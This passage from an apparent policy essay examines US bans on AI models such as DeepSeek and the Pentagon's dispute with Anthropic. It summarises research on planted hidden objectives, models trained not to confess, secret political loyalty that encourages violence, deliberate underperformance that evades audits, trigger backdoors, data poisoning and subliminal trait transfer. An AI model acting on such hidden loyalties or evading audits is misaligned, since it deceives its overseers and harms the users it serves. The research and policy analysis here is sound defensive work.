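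If they are right, R1 has one value that the Chinese state openly requires and another that nobody intended. The second could do more damage to a Tibetan charity or a company that serves one. It would also be hard to fit into a statute about sabotage, because the harm would have come from training for a different purpose. An agency wouldn't want defective code in its systems whatever the cause, and it could act on the measured defect without proving that anyone intended it.

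### Auditing a model for a hidden value

CrowdStrike had a good idea of which subjects to try, but an auditor looking for a hidden value usually does not. Researchers have measured how well such audits work by planting the value themselves. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model with the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in the system that scored its answers, then gave it to four teams that did not know the objective. Three teams found it, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. In another 2025 exercise, auditors who could only send prompts and read the answers failed to identify models that were deliberately underperforming.

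A single planted objective is a small sample, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models to audit by combining 14 behaviours with four training recipes. They also trained each model not to confess. Instead of human teams, they used an AI agent based on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. The agent interrogated each model, then could make ten guesses at its behaviour, and it succeeded if any guess was correct.

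With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having another model write many varied openings, which the target then continued as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Tools that examined the model's internal workings did less well than the best prompting tools. On the models whose training made them most resistant, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%.

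In one planted behaviour, the model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally, which resembles something a government buyer might fear. The agent rarely found this by talking to the model. When a tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model repeatedly produced users who worked at Anthropic, and the agent found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts.

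These rates probably understate what a determined government could do now, because it could investigate with much stronger models than Haiku 4.5. But ten guesses is generous, and Sheshadri and colleagues warn that values planted by a short round of fine-tuning may be easier to find than values that emerge gradually in training.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested a harder case for auditors. They fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen-2.5, an open-weight model from Alibaba, to be secretly loyal to one politician. When a user already held extreme views that would help that politician, the models encouraged the user to act on them, even through violence. They did so in about 70% of the conversations designed to trigger this behavior, and almost never in similar conversations about other politicians.

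They then tried five standard ways of questioning the models. When the auditor did not know which politician the model favoured, the detection rate was zero, even if the auditor knew what kind of conversation set off the behaviour. Knowing the politician raised the best rate to 17%, or five answers out of 30.

Inspecting the training data worked better. A monitoring model picked out the harmful examples even when they made up as little as 3% of the data, though it became less precise as they grew rarer. But training data is the evidence a buyer is least likely to have. Developers of open-weight models generally publish the weights but not the training data, and a developer that had planted a loyalty would be very unlikely to share the examples it used to do so.

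### How many tests would be enough?

A government could instead test each model before accepting it, as the Pentagon does with Claude. The Pentagon never explained why such tests would miss a hidden bias, but part of the reason is simple arithmetic.

Suppose a behaviour appears in a fraction *p* of prompts. One random test misses it with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once, a tester needs (1 − *p*)ⁿ to be 5% or less, which takes about 3/*p* tests when *p* is small.

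| How often the behaviour appears | Random tests needed | Appearances in a million prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3 million | 1 |

Computers can easily run three million prompts, but judging the answers is harder. A person who spent a minute on each answer would need about 25 working years. An AI judge is much faster, but if it erred as often as CrowdStrike's did, it would misjudge around 270,000 answers, and the tester would have to find one real case among them.

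The calculation also assumes that a tester can recognise the behaviour from a single answer. A refusal is easy to recognise, but a slant may show only in the average of many answers. To have a good chance of detecting a rise in vulnerable code from 19% to 27%, a tester would need roughly 400 answers with the political detail and 400 without.

Random testing works worst against an opponent, who can hide a behaviour behind a trigger that no tester will send. If the trigger is a sequence of four words from a vocabulary of 10,000, trying all 10¹⁶ possibilities at a billion a day would take about 27,000 years. A model could therefore pass every acceptance test and still contain the behaviour. Auditors can do better than random guessing, but *AI Integrity* (2026), a report on backdoors and secret loyalties, warns that comprehensive audits are expensive and that attackers can design backdoors to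 evade the known methods.

Testing is far more useful when the tester knows which prompts to try. A tester who gave R1 six prompts about Falun Gong would have a 95% chance of seeing it refuse at least once. An agency that tests a model on its own tasks should likewise find the common refusals, including most of those that would matter in daily work.

This limit on testing gives the Pentagon a better argument than the one in its file. If no practical test can rule out a rare hidden behaviour, testing is a weak substitute for exclusion, and the official has to ask who trained the model and why they might hide something. But the same limit applies to every frontier model the Pentagon might buy, so it cannot justify excluding one supplier without further evidence about that supplier.

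### Rules aimed at the values themselves

The federal government also has a policy that deals directly with a model's values. On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order that lets agencies buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions accurately and acknowledging uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means not slanting answers in favour of ideological dogmas.

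In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), issued that December, the White House Office of Management and Budget told agencies how to apply the order. New contracts for language models must require compliance with both principles. Vendors must at least provide their usage policy, a summary of the model and its training, guidance for users, and a way to report biased answers.

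An agency that wants more information can ask which outputs the vendor's filters block, how the vendor tested for bias, and what training took place abroad. It can also ask what the vendor changed to satisfy any government other than the US federal government. To answer honestly, DeepSeek would have to mention China's "core socialist values" rule, and an American developer would have to mention any changes it made for European or Californian law.

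The Department of Energy began applying the guidance in May 2026 through *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026). Its contracting officers must require bias testing and a plan for correcting any bias. The department also expects independent checks, such as prompt-pair analysis, in which a tester compares a model's answers to two prompts that differ only in, say, the political party they mention. The contract clause extends to subcontractors at every level.

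The order forbids developers to intentionally build partisan judgements into a model, except for judgements that the user asks for or can readily see. The exclusion power in section 4713, as the D.C. Circuit reads it, makes no similar allowance for openness. The budget office's remedy is also milder than exclusion, because the vendor normally gets a chance to fix the model first. The office wants contracts to allow termination when a vendor refuses to correct a problem the agency has identified.

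The approach has several weaknesses. It relies heavily on what vendors disclose, and a vendor with a secret loyalty will not disclose it. The budget office also advises agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data, such as model weights, where possible. The guidance lapses in December 2027 unless the office extends it. It encourages but does not require agencies to apply the principles to national security systems, which are the only systems section 3252 covers and the ones where a hidden value could do the most harm.

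Neutrality is also hard to define, and the government has an interest in the definition. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) notes that the order gives "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as an example of the ideological bias it is meant to keep out. A later administration might choose a different example, and a vendor's model could then be classed as biased even though its weights had not changed.

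Contract rules of this kind still work better than exclusion for values that a supplier has published or did not intend. They let an agency specify what it wants, measure what it got and ask for a correction, much as the CDC did informally. Exclusion works better for values the supplier is determined to hide, provided the agency has some reason to suspect them.

### Does exclusion only swap one set of values for another?

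Every model has values, so an agency that removes one supplier's model because of its values has to replace it with another model that has values of its own. The replacement may have biases that nobody has measured. In *Hawkish AI?*, Reynolds, Jensen and Atalan tested DeepSeek's model on more than 400 international crisis scenarios and found that its preferences were in line with those of other models already known to favour escalation. A tendency to escalate may matter more to a defence ministry than what a model says about Taiwan, and the developer's nationality would not have revealed it.

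This objection is strongest when no hostile state is involved. The Pentagon removed Claude partly because of what Anthropic had trained it to refuse. Other American developers also train their models to refuse some requests, and agreeing to allow "all lawful uses" does not remove those refusals from the weights. The Pentagon may still prefer another company's values, but it can act on that preference through an ordinary purchasing decision, without a finding of supply chain risk.

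Defenders of exclusion reply that a hostile state's values are a different matter. They are right, mostly because of Beijing's power over the developer. That power might justify a ban, while a 5% rate of misleading answers in English would not by itself. Chinese law requires companies to assist state intelligence work and, as CrowdStrike notes, obliges AI providers to explain their training data and algorithms to the authorities. The Chinese state can therefore learn far more about a Chinese model than an American buyer can, and it can order changes that the buyer would probably never detect.

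An American developer's slant is also easier to contest. Journalists, rivals and former employees can expose it, customers can complain, and a court can order the company to produce documents. These checks do not guarantee a neutral model, but they make a slant harder to hide for long. A hostile state also has a motive to hide values that will matter in a crisis, when its interests directly oppose the buyer's.

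The evidence from CAISI and CrowdStrike shows censorship, weak safeguards and some odd side effects. It does not show a planted loyalty or a deliberate backdoor. Given how poorly audits find such things, that absence is only mildly reassuring, and an agency could reasonably keep Chinese models out of a weapons system on the same grounds that led Congress to remove Kaspersky. The case is weaker for a model that sorts public comments on a farm rule, where a clerk can check the output and a mistake costs little. (Whether a ban can even keep track of a Chinese model after other companies have modified it is a separate difficulty.)

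An institution's own leaders, as well as foreign states, might want a secretly loyal model. Lamerton and Roger cite work by Davidson and colleagues, who argue that models secretly loyal to such leaders could help them stage a coup. If a model were secretly loyal to the Secretary of Defense, the Secretary, who has the power to exclude it under section 3252, would have the most to gain from leaving it in place.

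## Can a ban follow a model through fine-tuning and resale?

To exclude a supplier, an official has to name it. This was fairly easy with Kaspersky, which wrote its own software. A model may have several developers in different countries, and the company that sells it may have done the least work on it. In the foreword to a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese models, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) describe how a company can download a model once, after which it can be "adapted, renamed, and passed into other products". A ban on the original developer may not cover those products, and their buyers may not know that they contain that developer's model.

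### How a model loses its name

Fine-tuning leaves most of the original model in place, but the developer can publish the result under a new name. Alibaba's Qwen is the most popular starting point. Luong (2026) counts more than 100,000 Qwen derivatives on Hugging Face in *Two Loops*. Qwen's share of new fine-tunes and adaptations of open models rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, according to figures in Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*.

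Developers also merge models, for example by averaging the corresponding weights of two models. This usually works only if both come from the same base model. The merged model derives from both, and nobody can identify which part came from which.

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student can have a different design and need not contain any of the teacher's weights. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of distilling American models on a huge scale. Sequoia Capital, an investment firm, reports that Western labs also use Chinese models as teachers. Its example is Inkling, which the American lab Thinking Machines pretrained independently.

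The House report shows how easily a model's origin can go unnoticed. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main in-house model in its coding tool Cursor, on a base model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base model, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

The committees also examined Airbnb and the delivery company DoorDash. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on American infrastructure, including an assistant that handles about 80,000 customer interactions a day. DoorDash had approved 25 Chinese model families and was making more than trivial use of them. The weights are free to download, so neither company had paid a Chinese developer, and there is no invoice or contract from which an official could learn that the models were in use.

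### The bans now in force

The main ban for civilian agencies is the FASCSA order that Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin issued against DeepSeek on July 24, 2026. It requires agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove the ones they have. It also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). The order does not apply to national security systems.

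The department published the July order in October (Nagle, 2026, *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems*). Agencies had 60 days from its issuance to request an exception. If the department counted from the July date, that period would have ended on September 22. An American company selling a product built on DeepSeek's model could therefore have lost its federal customers before it was able to read the order. FASCSA gives the supplier named in a recommendation a chance to respond, but a company further down the chain is usually not named.

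Most of the department's reasons concern the version of the model that DeepSeek hosts. DeepSeek's servers are in China, it collects personal information, and Chinese intelligence could obtain prompts from government users. None of this applies when an American company runs a copy of the weights on its own machines. The order covers such copies too, but the department's only relevant reason is that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities".

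The order does not restrict private use, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). Under the rules in the Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2020), a FASCSA order affects a private company's own systems only to the extent that the order applies to the company as a federal contractor or subcontractor.

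Congress had already restricted some national security uses of DeepSeek. The defence act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, required the Pentagon to remove AI developed by DeepSeek or High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind it, and restricted contractors' use of that AI on Pentagon work. The same package restricted DeepSeek on the intelligence agencies' national security systems. Several states had acted earlier. In February 2025 New York and Virginia followed Texas in banning DeepSeek's app from government devices, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025).

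The FASCSA order names only DeepSeek and its affiliates, so it does not stop a civilian agency from using Qwen or Moonshot's Kimi. The No Adversarial AI Act would ban all models from foreign adversaries on federal systems, but it had not passed when its sponsor, John Moolenaar, promoted it in the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). The November report by Moolenaar and his fellow chairman Andrew Garbarino recommends a similar ban, with a narrow waiver process, and would extend it to federal contract work and the riskiest functions in critical infrastructure.

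### From DeepSeek to a defence contractor

Suppose DeepSeek publishes an open-weight model. Birchwood, an American company, fine-tunes it for programming and sells the result as Birch. A start-up has Birch answer a million programming questions and trains a smaller model, Sprig, on the answers. Another company builds a coding tool on Sprig, and a defence contractor's engineers use the tool to write software for the Army.

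No court has ruled on a chain like this, so the entries below are predictions. The column on named bans assumes they are worded as broadly as the civilian order.

| | Would a ban naming DeepSeek apply? | Could an agency use section 4713? | Could Commerce use the ICTS rules? | Who would know of the link to DeepSeek? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek's model** | Yes | Yes, if the agency is buying it | Yes | Everyone |
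| **Birch, the fine-tune** | Yes | Yes, against Birchwood | Probably | Birchwood, and anyone who compares the weights |
| **Sprig, trained on Birch's answers** | Doubtful | Yes on the wording, but hard to justify | Probably not | The start-up, if it looked into Birch |
| **The coding tool** | Doubtful | Yes on the wording, but hard to justify | Probably not | Perhaps nobody at the company |
| **The contractor's use of the tool** | Doubtful | Doubtful | Probably not | Almost certainly nobody at the contractor |

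Section 4713 controls purchases, so it does not cover an agency employee who downloads free model weights. A removal order closes that gap.

The powers still work reasonably well against Birch. Congress's Kaspersky ban covered products that Kaspersky had developed "in whole or in part", and most of Birch came from DeepSeek. Under section 4713, an agency could exclude Birchwood without suspecting it of anything, since the person who might interfere with a product doesn't have to be its seller. Birchwood would have 30 days to reply, and could offer tests or a version built on a different base model. The Commerce Department would also have a plausible case, because a Chinese company developed much of the technology and the department's own Kaspersky ban covered rebranded products.

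Sprig is a much harder case. It may contain none of DeepSeek's weights, and no one in China designed or supplied it, so it probably falls outside the ICTS rules. The civilian order's phrase "developed using DeepSeek implementations" might cover it, since Birch is arguably such an implementation and the start-up used Birch to develop Sprig. But the same reading might cover any program whose author once asked DeepSeek for help with a bug. It would also make DeepSeek's own models partly American, if the security agencies are right about where DeepSeek got its training data, so a workable rule would need a narrower reading.

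In principle, section 4713 reaches furthest along the chain, because it requires no foreign tie and applies to anyone who sells information technology to the agency. But an official would first have to know about the link to DeepSeek, and then exclude the sellers one at a time, explaining for each how its product could be used for sabotage.

The contractor is unlikely to supply that knowledge. The National Law Review, in its advice on the order against Acronis, tells contractors to make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether they sell or use the excluded company's products. Federal procurement rules define this as a search for information the contractor already has, and do not require an audit. The contractor's records would show the name of a coding tool. Even if the contractor asked the tool's maker, the maker could truthfully answer that the model came from an American start-up.

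Even a contractor that knew might be allowed to keep using Sprig's coding tool. The government's lawyers conceded that the section 3252 designation did not stop contractors from writing software with Claude. A court might read section 4713 the same way, since buying an ordinary software licence is not obviously a subcontract.

### Can a test reveal a model's ancestry?

If companies don't know or won't say where a model came from, an agency might try to work it out by examining the model itself, which researchers call fingerprinting. One method compares the weights of two models, which requires a copy of both. Another compares their answers to the same prompts and needs only the ability to use them.

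Cisco and its research partner VAIL tried both methods on Qwen and on Nemotron, a family of models from the American chipmaker Nvidia. SecurityWeek's *Think You've Eliminated Chinese AI?* reports that the Nemotron models built on Qwen weights were "substantially more similar to Qwen models than chance would predict". The relationship was still detectable after further training and a change of name.

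Cisco chose these families because some Nemotron models were known to use Qwen weights, so the researchers were only confirming a relationship. "More similar than chance" is also a weak basis for excluding a company. An agency would want to know how often the test misses a real descendant and how often it flags an unrelated model.

In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025), Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena tested whether one model was derived from another by comparing their outputs, without looking at the weights. They used unrelated models to establish how much resemblance to expect by coincidence. On two collections totaling more than 600 models, the test found 80% to 90% of the derived models, and 90% to 95% of the models it flagged were derived. The largest model had 4 billion weights, far fewer than a frontier model has.

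Those are good results for research, but a larger share of an agency's alarms would probably be false, because descendants of a banned model should be rarer in the agency's systems than in a test collection. Suppose a test finds 85% of real descendants and wrongly flags 1% of other models. If an agency had 1,000 models, 20 of them descended from DeepSeek's, the test would catch 17 and miss three. It would also wrongly flag about ten others, so more than a third of the models it flagged would be false alarms.

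Distillation makes the results harder to interpret. A student trained from a different base shares no weights with its teacher, so comparing weights would not reveal the link. Comparing answers might reveal it, but two models can also answer alike because both learned from a third. If DeepSeek and an American start-up both trained on Claude's outputs, their models could resemble each other even though neither came from the other. Fingerprinting is therefore a good way to choose which companies to question, and it can expose a false answer about a fine-tune like Birch, but it is much less useful against Sprig.

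### What can travel down the chain

A model's ancestry matters to security only if something harmful can pass from the original model to its derivatives. The chairmen assume in their foreword that every derivative carries "the original model's training and behavior". Cisco's results support the weaker claim that traces of the original remain detectable. A fine-tuned model can remain recognisably related to the original and still lose a particular behaviour or gain a new one.

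Two findings from 2025 help show when the danger is real. One concerns data poisoning, in which someone plants documents in a model's training data to change its behaviour. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), the source of Fedasiuk's figure of 250 documents, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights and tried to make each one produce gibberish whenever it saw a trigger phrase. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, although the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, these documents made up roughly 0.00016% of the training data.

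If the number of documents needed to poison a model stays roughly constant as models grow, almost anyone who can get a few hundred pages into a web crawl could attempt it. Many people had expected an attacker to need a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models much harder to poison. Producing gibberish is a fairly harmless behaviour, and 250 documents may not be enough to plant a subtle flaw in a frontier model with hundreds of billions of weights. But a ban on named sources could still miss the attacker, who need not be in the supply chain. If someone in Moscow poisoned an American developer's model, the only company an agency could exclude would be the developer that had been attacked.

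The other finding makes distillation look more dangerous. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues made a teacher model favour owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed any output that wasn't plain numbers, then trained a student model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student chose the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training. In a similar experiment, a teacher that had learned to give harmful answers passed on some of that tendency through numbers, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

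The effect generally disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models, which suggests that the numbers contained no hidden message about owls that any reader could decode. Cloud and colleagues explain this mathematically. Suppose the teacher and student start with identical weights, and a little training moves the teacher's weights in some direction. They proved that if the student then takes a small training step to imitate the teacher's outputs, on any subject, its weights cannot move in the opposite direction and will normally move partly in the same one. A student that starts from different weights has no such tendency, because the same adjustment has a different effect in a different network.

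The risk to Sprig therefore depends largely on which model the start-up built it from. If the start-up used a small DeepSeek model from the same base as Birch, Sprig could pick up a hidden trait from programming answers that look clean to a reviewer. If it used Meta's Llama, that is unlikely, though Sprig could still learn bad habits that are visible in the answers, such as writing a particular kind of insecure code.

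Hidden traits pass most easily between models with a shared base, and fingerprinting also works best on these models. This gives some support to bans that follow a model's weights. The case for extending a ban to every model that has learned from a Chinese model's answers is much weaker, and finding them all would be much harder.

### An ingredients list for AI

The House chairmen want an "AI bill of materials" and a standard for recording where models come from. The bill of materials is borrowed from ordinary software, where it lists a program's components so that users can check whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. A model's dependencies, as the Cisco researchers put it, are "embedded in the learned weights themselves", so the people who trained the model have to supply the list.

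Cisco proposes that the list record the base model, how the developer derived the new model from it, the main datasets, any teacher models and other sources of synthetic data, the licences, and who still has access after deployment. *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, goes into more detail on data. It recommends recording the exact version and origin of each source, how much text came from it and how the developer processed it. It also recommends checksums (short codes computed from a file that change if anyone alters the file) and digital signatures for each saved version of the model.

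Such a list could have connected the contractor's coding tool to DeepSeek. The tool's maker would list Sprig, the start-up would list Birch as Sprig's teacher, and Birchwood would list DeepSeek's model as Birch's base. If researchers later found a backdoor in DeepSeek's model, everyone along the chain would know to check for it. The list may be most useful for finding affected products in this way, whether the original developer is Chinese or American.

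The chain of records breaks at the first company that leaves something out. A checksum can show that a buyer received the same weights that someone tested, but not whether the developer disclosed using a particular teacher model. Outsiders can't practically repeat the training to check whether the listed ingredients produce the same model. Even a careful developer may not know everything that went into its model, because text collected from the web now includes a lot written by other models. An entry for billions of pages of web text also wouldn't reveal 250 poisoned pages among them.

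Even a complete list of what went into a model gives little information about how the model behaves, just as a food label can warn a buyer about peanuts but not about salmonella. An agency that sees "Base model: Qwen" can use it to decide which questions to ask, but it still has to test the model for its own work.

Fedasiuk would also have the label state where a service processes its users' data, which buyers often need to know more urgently than what a model was derived from. He concedes that disclosure "will catch the negligent, not the indifferent", since a start-up trying to save money may read the label and use the model anyway. He also suggests that Commerce use the ICTS rules to require provenance records and automated scanning from sites that host models. Security researchers had flagged some 352,000 suspicious files on one such site, Hugging Face, by April 2025. Commerce would then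 be using a power to ban transactions to regulate a few large distributors, most of which are easier to find than the thousands of developers who upload to them.

### Why ban the source anyway?

A ban can be worthwhile even if it misses Sprig. The most likely way for DeepSeek to get federal information is for an employee to paste a document into its app, and the ban stops that if agencies enforce it. Employees can comply without knowing which other models were built from DeepSeek's, and agencies can block DeepSeek's addresses on their networks. Serious attackers can find other routes, but each is slower and less certain than having federal employees send documents to a server in China.

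A clear rule also helps buyers. A contracting officer can apply "no DeepSeek products" without understanding distillation, and can require suppliers to certify that they comply. A supplier that knowingly certifies falsely risks prosecution and heavy damages under the laws against defrauding the government. Birchwood therefore has a strong reason to tell the truth about its base model, even if no test would detect a lie.

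Another reason to act now is that Chinese models become harder to find with every new derivative. Finding them is harder than replacing them. DoorDash told the committees that replacing a Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most other uses almost immediately. That is much quicker than taking equipment off mobile phone masts, so the chairmen's comparison of Chinese models to Huawei's equipment is only partly right.

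The best argument against a wider ban is that it would fall mainly on people who have done nothing wrong. Fedasiuk calls an outright ban on Chinese models unenforceable, because DeepSeek and Qwen are available from dozens of sites, and warns that it could cover thousands of derivatives whose developers have no connection to Chinese security services. Nearly 200 start-ups have written to the administration to oppose restrictions, according to CEPA's *AI Confusion*, a commentary from a Washington think tank. The best American open-weight model ranked tenth on the list the House committees used, behind six Chinese models. Without the Chinese models, a company that wants to run its own copy may have to accept a worse model or pay a closed developer, which is a harder choice than Kaspersky's customers faced.

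Some supporters of restrictions have broader aims than keeping sabotage out of government systems. CNAS (2026), another Washington think tank, complains that Chinese models are displacing American open-source developers and helping the Chinese military. CEPA reports that Dean Ball, a former White House official now at OpenAI, favours official guidance that would make Chinese models legally riskier for American companies to use. These may be good reasons for a trade policy, but they are not evidence that a particular model in a particular office could be used for spying.

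A ban on a named developer's hosted services, its own models and their direct fine-tunes is therefore easy to defend in sensitive government work, because officials can explain the danger and often check compliance. Extending the ban to everything that ever learned from the developer's models has a perverse effect under the present rules, because a contractor has to report what it already knows. A company that carefully traces its models' origins takes on a legal risk that a company with no records avoids.

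## How much control does a vendor keep after delivery?

A vendor's control over a model after delivery depends less on the vendor's nationality than on where the model runs and who operates the machines. DeepSeek cannot access a copy of its model running on a disconnected computer in Virginia, but an American developer that rents out a model over the internet can change it or switch it off at any time. This kind of control mattered in the Pentagon's case against Anthropic because Emil Michael warned in his risk memorandum that the company could disable Claude during a military operation.

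### Six levers and four arrangements

A vendor may have six ways to influence a model that a customer already uses. It can cut off access by closing an account or shutting down the service. It can change the model by substituting a new version or rewriting the standing instructions that accompany every request. It can filter requests, using separate software to block a question or an answer. It can watch how customers use the model. It can enforce its contract, for example by suing a customer that breaks the usage policy. It can also decide through training how the next version will behave.

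The arrangement determines which of these powers the vendor has. The vendor may host the model on its own servers, or a cloud company such as Amazon or Google may run the model and sell access to it. A government may install the model on a closed network, with no connection to the public internet. A customer may also download open weights and run them on its own machines. The table describes typical cases, but a particular contract may differ.

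| Can the vendor... | Vendor's hosted service | Commercial cloud | Closed government network | Downloaded open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cut off access?** | Yes, at once | Usually only through the cloud company | No, but it can stop supplying new versions | No |
| **Change the model in use?** | Yes, perhaps without the customer noticing | Sometimes; it may also retire old versions | Only if the customer installs the change | No |
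| **Filter requests?** | Yes | Depends on who runs the filter | Only with a filter the customer has installed | No |
| **Watch use?** | Yes, within the contract's privacy terms | Depends on what the cloud company shares | No | No |
| **Enforce contract terms?** | Yes, by suspending the account or suing | Yes, but it may not see a breach | Only in court or at renewal, if it learns of a breach | Only by suing over the licence |
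| **Shape the next version?** | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the customer decides whether to install it | Yes, but the customer can ignore it |

Most of these controls remain when a model runs on a commercial cloud, but some pass to the cloud provider, which may have its own ties to the developer. *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), which Anthropic filed in the D.C. Circuit, names Google and Amazon Web Services as the only publicly held companies that own 10% or more of Anthropic's stock.

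Access to a hosted model can end suddenly. The Spectator's *America's Anthropic blackout won't make the world safer*, a commentary, describes a letter that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent to Anthropic on a Friday afternoon, ordering the company to suspend every foreign national's access to two of its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no way to block only foreign nationals, so it shut off both models for all users. A ministry in London that relied on either model would have lost it because of an order from Washington. The American government had seen much the same danger in Russia's power over Kaspersky.

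A developer cannot recall copies of a model that others have downloaded. The Spectator Australia describes a model without its hardware as "essentially a file", which people can copy endlessly at almost no cost.

### Where Claude Gov fits

Claude Gov, Anthropic's version for national security users, falls in the closed-network category, with a cloud company or contractor as the intermediary between Anthropic and the military. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks and the first to build custom models for national security customers. He listed intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation among the models' uses.

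As part of the customisation, Anthropic was retraining Claude Gov to accept work that Claude usually refuses, such as handling classified information, according to The Argument's *Anthropic is somehow both too dangerous to allow*.

The safeguards outside the model are also weaker for Claude Gov than for commercial Claude. The August judgment of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes a monitor that scores prompts for risk. Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the monitor cannot block a request or affect the model's behaviour. The Centers for Disease Control was using commercial Claude when it encountered refusals in 2025, so those refusals are poor evidence about Claude Gov.

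Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, and Thiyagu Ramasamy, the head of its public sector business, gave Judge Lin most of the technical evidence. They stated in their declarations that Anthropic hands a finished model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors, and that once the model is running, Anthropic cannot see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down.

To change Claude Gov's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a complete replacement. The Pentagon and its cloud providers then test the replacement with prompts that imitate real tasks, and compare the results with baselines and with people's answers. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests, and only responds to feedback and requests.

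### What the government conceded and what it left alone

Lin ruled without a trial, based on evidence that nobody seriously disputed. The government expressly accepted some points and offered nothing against others.

| Point | The government's position |
|---|---|
| **Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" AI model** | Conceded |
| **Anthropic could not disrupt a deployed copy during an operation** | Offered no evidence that it could, which Lin treated as a concession |
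| **Anthropic only supplies the model, and others deploy it** | Did not dispute |
| **The Pentagon decides when to install a new version** | Did not contest |
| **A deployed model stays the same, and Anthropic cannot see the prompts** | Left unrebutted |
| **The existing tests would find vulnerabilities that Anthropic had introduced** | Left unrebutted |

The government had stopped defending the kill-switch claim by the time it asked for final judgment. It wrote in one filing that whether Anthropic had real-time access to a deployed model "is not DoW's true concern". The Pentagon and its contractors run the systems, and Michael told the court that the department was auditing Anthropic's existing technology for malicious or unintended intrusions. They were well placed to find a remote shut-off, and the government never said they had found one, which is fairly good evidence that none exists.

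The government's silence is much weaker evidence about the tests. Anthropic claimed that they would catch anything it had planted, which is probably too strong, because no practical test can rule out a rare behaviour with a hidden trigger. The government could have made that argument, but it instead relied on Ramasamy's description of the tests in its own request for judgment.

Lin's technical findings concern Claude on the Pentagon's own systems, so they also leave out much of what contractors do. Defence contractors connect to Claude through programming interfaces for their government work, and some of those connections presumably run to Anthropic's servers or to a commercial cloud, where Anthropic has more control. The exclusion that the D.C. Circuit was reviewing covered the use of Claude "by the Department or its contractors". The fear that Anthropic might cut off or alter Claude is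 far more realistic for a contractor with a hosted account than for a classified network, so the government would have had a better case if it had treated the two separately.

### "Trapped in amber"

The judges on the D.C. Circuit showed little interest in the kill switch. According to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, Judge Katsas told Anthropic's lawyer at the oral argument in May to "forget about the concern about the kill switch in real time", because the Pentagon would still have an unpredictable model. He also thought it made little difference whether the court considered the current Claude or the one the Pentagon would need in three months, since AI would be "totally different" by then.

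The September ruling took the same approach. Anthropic had told the court that it had no "back door or remote 'kill switch'". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), the majority answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) quotes Katsas describing the fear that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it doing work that the Pentagon considered necessary and allowed by the contract.

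This argument is stronger than the claim it replaced, because only Anthropic can make the next Claude, and the Pentagon can't see how it does so. A military that keeps an old model may face an enemy with a newer one. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the judges that the software might contain red lines "that the government isn't aware of", according to Bloomberg Government.

The government told Lin that Anthropic could secretly change the model in advance to reflect its own moral judgements, whatever rights a signed contract gave the Pentagon. That is true, but it undercuts the demand that started the dispute, which was that Anthropic accept "all lawful uses". If Anthropic could plant a restriction after accepting, its acceptance would not have made Claude safe. Lin likewise concluded that Anthropic could not have avoided the government's measures by agreeing to the Pentagon's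 terms.

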